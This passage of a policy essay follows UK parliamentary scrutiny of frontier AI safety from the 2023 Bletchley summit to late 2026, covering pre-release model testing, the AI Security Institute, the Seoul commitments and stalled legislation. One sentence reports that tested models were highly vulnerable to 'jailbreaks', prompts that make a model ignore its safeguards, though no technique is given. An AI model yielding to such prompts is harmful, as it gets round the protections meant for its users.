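Mian denied that the government had fallen behind, and said that people had "massively oversold" the split between present and future risks. Clifford also rejected the split, because the models that worried him were due in 2024. Their objection to the split was reasonable, and the summit did discuss bias, but it had not tried to settle Clark's question of who would enforce rules about bias in a letting agency or a police force.

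Peers made the same complaint. The Bishop of Oxford spoke about AI on 13 November and warmly welcomed Sunak's ambition, according to Church in Parliament's *King's Speech Debate* (2023). The next day Lord Patel, an independent peer, credited the bishop with making the case that regulation should cover the broader societal context as well as safety. Viscount Colville, also independent, asked which regulator would examine bias when companies let algorithms manage or dismiss their staff.

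Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for children's safety online, gave the most specific example. She told the Lords that at least three laws covered making, sharing or viewing child sexual abuse images, but none covered the AI models that create them. One model had produced more than 20,000 images within hours. She wanted the government to use its data protection bill to make it an offence to train, share or possess such software. The ministers' main reasons for delay did not apply, because the harm was well understood and a suitable bill was already before Parliament. Kidron also objected that talk of existential threat made "fabulous headlines" but left everyone else feeling powerless over a technology that people build and sell.

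Elections were the only present harm for which a minister gave something close to a deadline. A fake recording of Starmer swearing had circulated a few months before, and MPs on Clark's committee asked what would be ready for the local elections in May 2024. Donelan would not promise a trial by then. She said that another department led the work and that watermarks and detection software might not prove robust. But when Clark asked about the general election, she said she "absolutely" expected "robust mechanisms in place" by then.

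### Who was left out

Richard Thomson, for the SNP, accused the government of actively excluding the devolved administrations from the summit, and asked for an assurance that it would not do so again. Donelan did not give one. She said that she had met her Scottish and Welsh counterparts days earlier, that AI was not a devolved matter, and that the UK government had represented the people of Scotland. When Thomson's colleague Deidre Brock said that she did not "buy" these excuses, Donelan repeated her answer. The fact that AI is not devolved explains why the UK government negotiated the Declaration, but it is a less convincing reason to exclude the Scottish and Welsh governments from the summit, since they run the hospitals and schools where Donelan hoped AI would do the most good.

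Kevin Brennan, a Labour MP, asked why the creative industries had no place at a summit on a technology that threatened their existence. He called the later meeting the government had offered them a "sop", and said the technology platforms were not even attending it. Donelan replied that a two-day summit on frontier AI could not include everybody. She said ministers had held several round tables with the sector beforehand, and officials were bringing the two industries together to write a code of practice.

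Viscount Chandos, a Labour peer, regretted the absence of workers' representatives and called the summit "at best a score draw". When Bob Blackman, a Conservative MP, raised the fear of job losses, Donelan replied that 60% of today's jobs had not existed in 1940 and that AI would create new ones.

### Capacity and security

Rodda asked how much of the computing power meant for the new institute was "available and operational", given that the government had owned less than Finland or Italy earlier in the year. Donelan listed £900 million for a very large supercomputer in Edinburgh and £300 million for research facilities in Cambridge and Bristol, the first of which would start that year, so none of it was running yet. By 13 December the Cambridge machine was a few weeks away and the Bristol one was due the next summer. Clark asked whether the machines were for academics or for small companies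 that could not afford their own. Donelan said they were meant to give researchers access, not to subsidise "the likes of Google". Her department was still working out how smaller businesses would get access and would publish the details later.

Rodda also asked who would look for uses of AI in public services, now that the institute had taken on the taskforce's experts but not that part of its work. Donelan said her department would work with the Cabinet Office, and in December she mentioned a new unit there that was hiring people for this work.

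Mian had given MPs a two-year total for the institute's own budget. When Baroness Harding asked about the budget, which she believed was £100 million a year, Camrose told peers that it was about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in all.

Stephen Doughty, a Labour MP, asked for an assurance that the government was urgently assessing how hostile states were already using AI as a weapon, from disinformation to chemical and nuclear threats. Donelan pointed to the risk papers published before the summit and said ministers were working on misuse at home and abroad. She didn't say whether anyone was assessing particular states, though a minister might not want to disclose that in public.

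Rebecca Long Bailey, another Labour MP, asked about conflicts of interest at the institute, whose chair, Hogarth, had invested widely in technology companies. Donelan said that so few people understood frontier AI that they might all fit in one railway carriage, and that anyone with the right experience would have some conflicts. Munby had gone through Hogarth's investments line by line. Hogarth, who was unpaid, had agreed to sell every holding related to the taskforce's work at its value on the day of his appointment, so that he could not profit from the role. The department would not publish a running account of the sales, partly because doing so might move the market. Long Bailey concluded that MPs would "just have to take your word for it", and Munby agreed that the process usually worked that way.

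Donelan had cited the companies' willingness to sign agreements and publish safety policies as proof of good faith. Clark replied that large companies often welcome rules that make it harder for others to catch up. Donelan said that she was not "pulling up the drawbridge" and that officials also consulted small firms and civil society.

### Copyright, data and competition law

Peers spent much more time than MPs on the material companies use to train their models. The Earl of Devon, an intellectual property lawyer, asked on 14 November how the government would make technology companies seek the consent of copyright holders. Camrose admitted that progress on the code of practice was "slow", because the two sides disagreed about the law in several countries. A fortnight later he told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that he had hoped to have the code by the end of the year, but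 that both sides had asked for more time. He said he might have to consider legislation if they could not agree.

Camrose was asked whether the government would at least state its view of present copyright law. He said that copying a protected work without permission was an infringement unless an exception applied, but that the data within a work had no such protection, so the answer depended on the model. He declined to issue a formal statement. He feared that strict British rules would send developers abroad to train their models. Harding replied that the same could be said of any copyright law, and he conceded that this was fair "in principle". He thought AI was different because it could copy so much, so quickly and so cheaply, though that seems to support a firm rule as much as a voluntary one.

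Holmes suggested the smaller step of making developers publish the data and intellectual property they train on. In reply, Camrose praised the companies' published safety policies, which are different from disclosures of training material. He later told the committee that he would consider a transparency requirement.

Kidron asked whether the data protection bill would give researchers access to data. Camrose promised to write to her and meet her. Patel supported her, saying that without health records British researchers could not develop tools such as AI that reads retinal scans. Camrose also wanted to use the records, but said that no data was more private.

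Baroness Stowell, the Conservative chair of the Lords committee, thought that competition would decide who benefited from AI, and that Parliament had "a rare moment of steerage" while a few large firms were still establishing themselves. She feared that ministers would weaken the digital markets bill by giving those firms wider grounds to appeal against the regulator. Lord Allan of Hallam, a Liberal Democrat, worried instead that companies agreeing common safety standards might break competition law, which restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. He asked Camrose to raise this with the Competition and Markets Authority. "Yes, indeed," said Camrose, who added that AI would force regulators to work together in unfamiliar ways and that a new risk team in his department would help them. He did not say whether companies could safely agree standards in the meantime.

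## What became of the undertakings, 2024 to December 2026

The AI Safety Institute that ministers launched in November 2023 has a new name and now tests the leading American models before their release. Ministers also said in 2023 that Parliament would eventually have to legislate, but as of December 2026, under the second prime minister since Sunak, the UK has no law on frontier AI, and the business secretary has argued against passing one.

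### Testing before release

Donelan had assured MPs that the models due by the spring of 2024 would be tested before release. In *AI Safety Research*, a written statement of 16 April, Donelan (2024) reported that she and the US Commerce Secretary had signed a memorandum of understanding. The two countries' institutes would develop a shared approach to evaluating models, exchange information and perhaps staff, and run at least one joint test. That test would be on "a publicly accessible model", so it would not show whether companies were giving access to their unreleased ones. Donelan also said that the UK institute was already evaluating advanced systems, but did not say which ones or at what stage.

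In May the institute published its first results, for five unnamed large language models. All five were highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. On 23 May, the day after Sunak called a general election, the junior minister Saqib Bhatti told MPs that the institute had also conducted "its first pre-deployment testing" (House of Commons, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Labour's Chris Bryant asked whether the companies at Bletchley had shared their models with the institute before release, "as the Prime Minister pledged they would". Bhatti answered several of Bryant's other questions but not this one.

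The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee responded to Bhatti's claim five days later. According to Rowe in *MPs on AI*, the committee found that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models before release. Clark, speaking for the committee, called on the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models. Bhatti's claim and the committee's finding could both be true, since some companies could have cooperated while others did not, but together they mean that Donelan's assurance held for only part of the industry.

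Clark described the Bletchley agreement as one in which developers "would submit new models" to the institute, and Rowe wrote that the refusals breached it. The published text contained no such promise, so a company that withheld its model did not breach the agreement, although it went against how ministers had described the agreement to Parliament.

Access improved afterwards. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. On 17 November 2025 a minister told peers that the British institute had tested more than 30 frontier models (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a Labour minister, gave peers almost the same figure in June 2026 (Hansard, 2026), so it looks more like a stock line than an updated count. Neither answer distinguished tests before release from tests after it.

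The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a fuller account on 8 July 2026, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, told him that the institute had no legal power to demand models and therefore was not testing any. The institute did lack that power, but it was testing models. Narayan said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the institute had evaluated "all the core frontier models" the three had recently produced. He did not know about "the first generation of models", which presumably includes the ones Donelan had in mind.

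Maynard then asked how good the tests were. He said the institute had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from a compressed testing window. Narayan disputed this, saying the results were in the companies' own safety documents, and offered to send the committee more detail. The institute could, however, have produced results without having time to finish its tests. A compressed window is consistent with Clifford's warning to MPs in 2023 that competition would make long tests expensive for the companies.

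Maynard also asked whether Britain could stop a model from being released. "We cannot stop those models," Narayan said. He added that Britain also could not stop capable Chinese models, which are increasingly available for anyone to download. He wanted the country to prepare for the risks instead of relying on containment.

Narayan defended voluntary access on the grounds that it worked. He argued that the companies had no legal reason to come to London and came because the institute was good at testing. He thought anyone who wanted a statute should show that it would do better. This is a stronger argument than Donelan could make in 2023, when there was hardly any testing to point to. But Narayan also called the access "very tenuous". Liam Byrne, the committee's Labour chair, had said earlier in the hearing that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in recent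 weeks. If so, access can be delayed even when a company is willing to cooperate.

Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The MPs called the institute's work "invaluable" but said that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. They listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment and the lack of controls on how companies use a model internally before they release it.

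### The institute's remit, money and legal status

The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In 2023 the government had planned to test for bias, so the change in practice settled the argument about present harms that Mian and Clifford had called a false choice.

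Narayan said the institute was studying cyber risks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. It passes its findings to the national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre. Lloyd told peers that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of these findings, which is probably the best evidence that the testing has made a difference.

Ministers have become vaguer about funding. Donelan promised funding for the rest of the decade, and Camrose put it at about £65 million a year. Lloyd said in June 2026 that the government would give the institute "the funding it needs" through the spending review, but did not state an amount.

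The institute still has no statutory basis. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, told the same debate that a future government could repurpose it or shut it down overnight. He thought this a real danger if Britain ever had a government that shared the US President's view of AI governance. He had drafted a private member's bill to make the institute an independent statutory body that would carry out testing and advise Parliament, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot for debating time. His proposal would protect the institute from ministers but, as he described it, would not oblige any company to hand over a model.

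The institute does have friends in both main parties. Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, was pleased that Labour had kept it.

### Seoul, the later summits and the science report

Scully had told MPs to expect a "mini virtual Summit" in South Korea, but the meeting in May 2024 was bigger. Donelan travelled to Seoul, and Bhatti reported that ministers from more than 28 nations took part.

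Sixteen companies, including some from China and the Middle East, signed frontier AI safety commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, explaining how it measured the risks of its models and which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep a risk below its threshold. The Bletchley testing statement contained no such promise. But the companies would set the thresholds themselves, taking advice from governments "as appropriate", and each would judge whether it had kept to them.

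Bryant asked whether developers were "still marking their own homework". Sunak had said in 2023 that the country should not rely on them doing so. Bhatti agreed that the commitments were voluntary and said the government would legislate "when the time is right". He later told another MP that the companies had agreed not to build or release models that "test the thresholds". The commitments they signed were less strict and allowed them to go ahead if they believed their safeguards were adequate.

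The governments agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for a model's ability to help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons. Bryant asked what legal force these would have in Britain and whether China had signed the statement. Bhatti answered neither question. China had taken part but had not signed. When Mark Logan, a Conservative, asked about keeping China involved, Bhatti said it was important for China to be "in the room".

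Bhatti described the Bletchley agreement more carefully than Donelan, who had announced an agreement on "Government-led testing". He told the House that leaders and companies had agreed "the principle that states have a role in testing", which is close to the published text. He also reported that the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the EU had set up similar bodies since November, and that leaders had agreed to link them in a network to share information about models and safety incidents.

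The government kept its undertaking on the science report more fully than any other. Clifford had said the report would be ready for the next summit, and Bengio's team published an interim version the week before Seoul. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN had nominated experts, and the institute provided the secretariat. According to Bhatti, the report said that all existing methods of assessing an advanced model's risks had limitations, and that experts disagreed even about what current systems could do. Those limitations apply to the institute's own tests. Kyle sent the final version, now called the International AI Safety Report, to the chair of the Commons science committee on 29 January 2025, in time for the Paris summit (Kyle, 2025). A second edition followed in February 2026.

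Safety became less prominent at the summits. Clifford had told MPs that each summit's subject was up to the hosts. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and the UK and the United States declined to sign the declaration. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026.

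Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July 2026, has said he will put AI "centre stage" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 and work towards a global code (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Byrne's committee has gone further, asking for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

### Elections and copyright

Donelan had told Clark that she "absolutely" expected robust mechanisms against deepfakes to be in place by the general election. Six weeks before the election, Bhatti said he was "confident that we are prepared" but could not go into detail about malicious actors. Camrose had told peers in March that no technology for labelling AI content had yet proved workable at scale, so any mechanisms could not have relied much on watermarks.

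The copyright code of practice was never produced. Bryant told the Commons in May 2024 that the working group had collapsed, and asked what the new plan was. Bhatti said that the work was continuing. Labour ministers began new talks with peers in November 2025 and said it would be premature to decide on legislation before the talks finished. When peers raised copyright again in June 2026, Lloyd ended her reply with seven minutes of the debate remaining, saying "I fear that I am not going to do justice to the topic".

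### Legislation under the Conservatives

The government published its response to the White Paper consultation on 6 February 2024, missing Donelan's original deadline of the end of 2023 but meeting her revised one. In her written statement, Donelan said that AI would "ultimately require legislative action across jurisdictions, once understanding of risk has matured". The response set out "early thinking" on binding requirements for developers of highly capable general-purpose systems. This went beyond the White Paper and made official what Camrose had told the Lords committee he suspected. In the meantime, the government gave regulators £10 million to build expertise and asked them to publish their plans for AI by the end of April.

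Lord Holmes's bill had its main Lords debate on 22 March. Camrose (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, expressed "reservations" on the government's behalf. A team inside DSIT was already coordinating the regulators, so he saw no need yet for the AI Authority that Holmes proposed. He also thought it too early to make companies appoint officers responsible for AI, even those building the most capable models. But he said the government anticipated "having to introduce" the "due regard" duty after an initial period without it, and he promised an update later in the year on rules for frontier developers.

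Peers passed the bill on 10 May and sent it to the Commons. Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, told Camrose that Sunak had taken the lead internationally and that the government was now losing momentum. Camrose disagreed and repeated that it was better to understand the risks before legislating. Twelve days later Sunak called the election. The bill fell when that Parliament ended, and the government lost office before it published the update.

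### Legislation under Labour

By then Labour had said what its law would contain. In the Seoul debate, Bryant told MPs that frontier companies would have to report before training a model above a certain level of capability, carry out safety tests, and maintain strong information security. When Bhatti said immediately afterwards that Labour "cannot tell us what they would legislate for", Bryant replied, "We just told you." His outline did not cover who would enforce these duties or whether anyone could block a release, but it answered much of the complaint Metcalfe had made in December.

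Labour won the election in July 2024. In its first King's Speech, the government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it did not list a bill. On 17 November 2025 Holmes asked about the timing of this legislation. The minister replied that she could not confirm it, that the government would keep Parliament informed about any consultations, and that AI "is already regulated in the UK". Donelan and Camrose had made the same argument two years earlier. Holmes said this government's position, like the last one's, was "wait and see".

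Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, challenged the argument about existing law in a Westminster Hall debate the next month (Hansard (2025)). He said that a regulator can audit what happened when a human provides a regulated service, but that nobody had an equivalent way to enforce the rules on an AI tool providing the same service.

The King's Speech of May 2026 had no AI bill. It announced a bill on "regulating for growth", under which businesses could test new products in controlled trials with regulators' permission. When peers debated AI law on 4 June, Lord Clement-Jones called the lack of an AI bill "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". Lord Watson, a Labour peer, asked his own front bench why it had dropped binding rules on developers. He pointed to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had decided not to release publicly because of its dangerous capabilities, and said another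 company might not make the same choice.

Lloyd's first reply did not explain the change, and Harper used the time left to ask her again. Lloyd answered that AI was a general-purpose technology, that regulators understood their own sectors, and that government should therefore regulate most AI "at the point of use". This is a reasonable way to deal with AI in a bank or a hospital, but it does not address Watson's worry. He was concerned about what a model can do before any bank or hospital has it, and the 2024 promise had also covered that stage.

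Not everyone in the debate wanted an AI bill. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, argued that Anthropic's decision to send Mythos to the institute showed that companies already had a commercial reason to take safety seriously, and that regulation would favour large firms with compliance departments. Harper wanted a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt a set of principles, which is roughly the "due regard" duty that his own government had never introduced.

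Pressure grew over the autumn. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that peers had asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that threatened national security. At Labour's conference Narayan nevertheless said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, thought this overstated: developers who train on unlicensed material risk being sued by its owners, but the law does not ban them from developing a model.

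The nearest thing to a frontier AI law is an amendment the government tabled to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would set the details through secondary legislation after consulting industry. Smith (2026), who opposes the clause, reads it much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She argues that if an energy company relied on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, and ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing, wherever it was based. The Commons considered Lords amendments to the bill on 24 November, and it was still going through Parliament on 28 November,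 according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

Even on Smith's reading, this would be a power over cyber security and critical suppliers, not a general duty to submit frontier models for testing. No such duty exists, and the government has not introduced a bill to create one. Byrne's committee said in November that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance", and recommended several kinds of legislation, including a duty on developers to prevent harm.

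On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new law that would require AI models to be tested before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The head of MI6 had just called for this to become the norm. Reynolds said that a law would be counterproductive, that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, and that no country could pass one alone. If Smith is right about the cyber clause, Reynolds's own government had asked seven weeks earlier for a limited power to require such testing.

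His reason differs from the one ministers gave in 2023. Donelan and Camrose said that nobody understood the risks well enough to legislate. Narayan now calls them the most important risks the country faces, and the government bases its case on Britain's dependence on foreign companies. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Smith's article offers some evidence, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, which has an AI law. That gap is small compared with the fear that Britain would be cut off altogether. But the figures cover only releases to customers, and officials also worry that the institute would lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.
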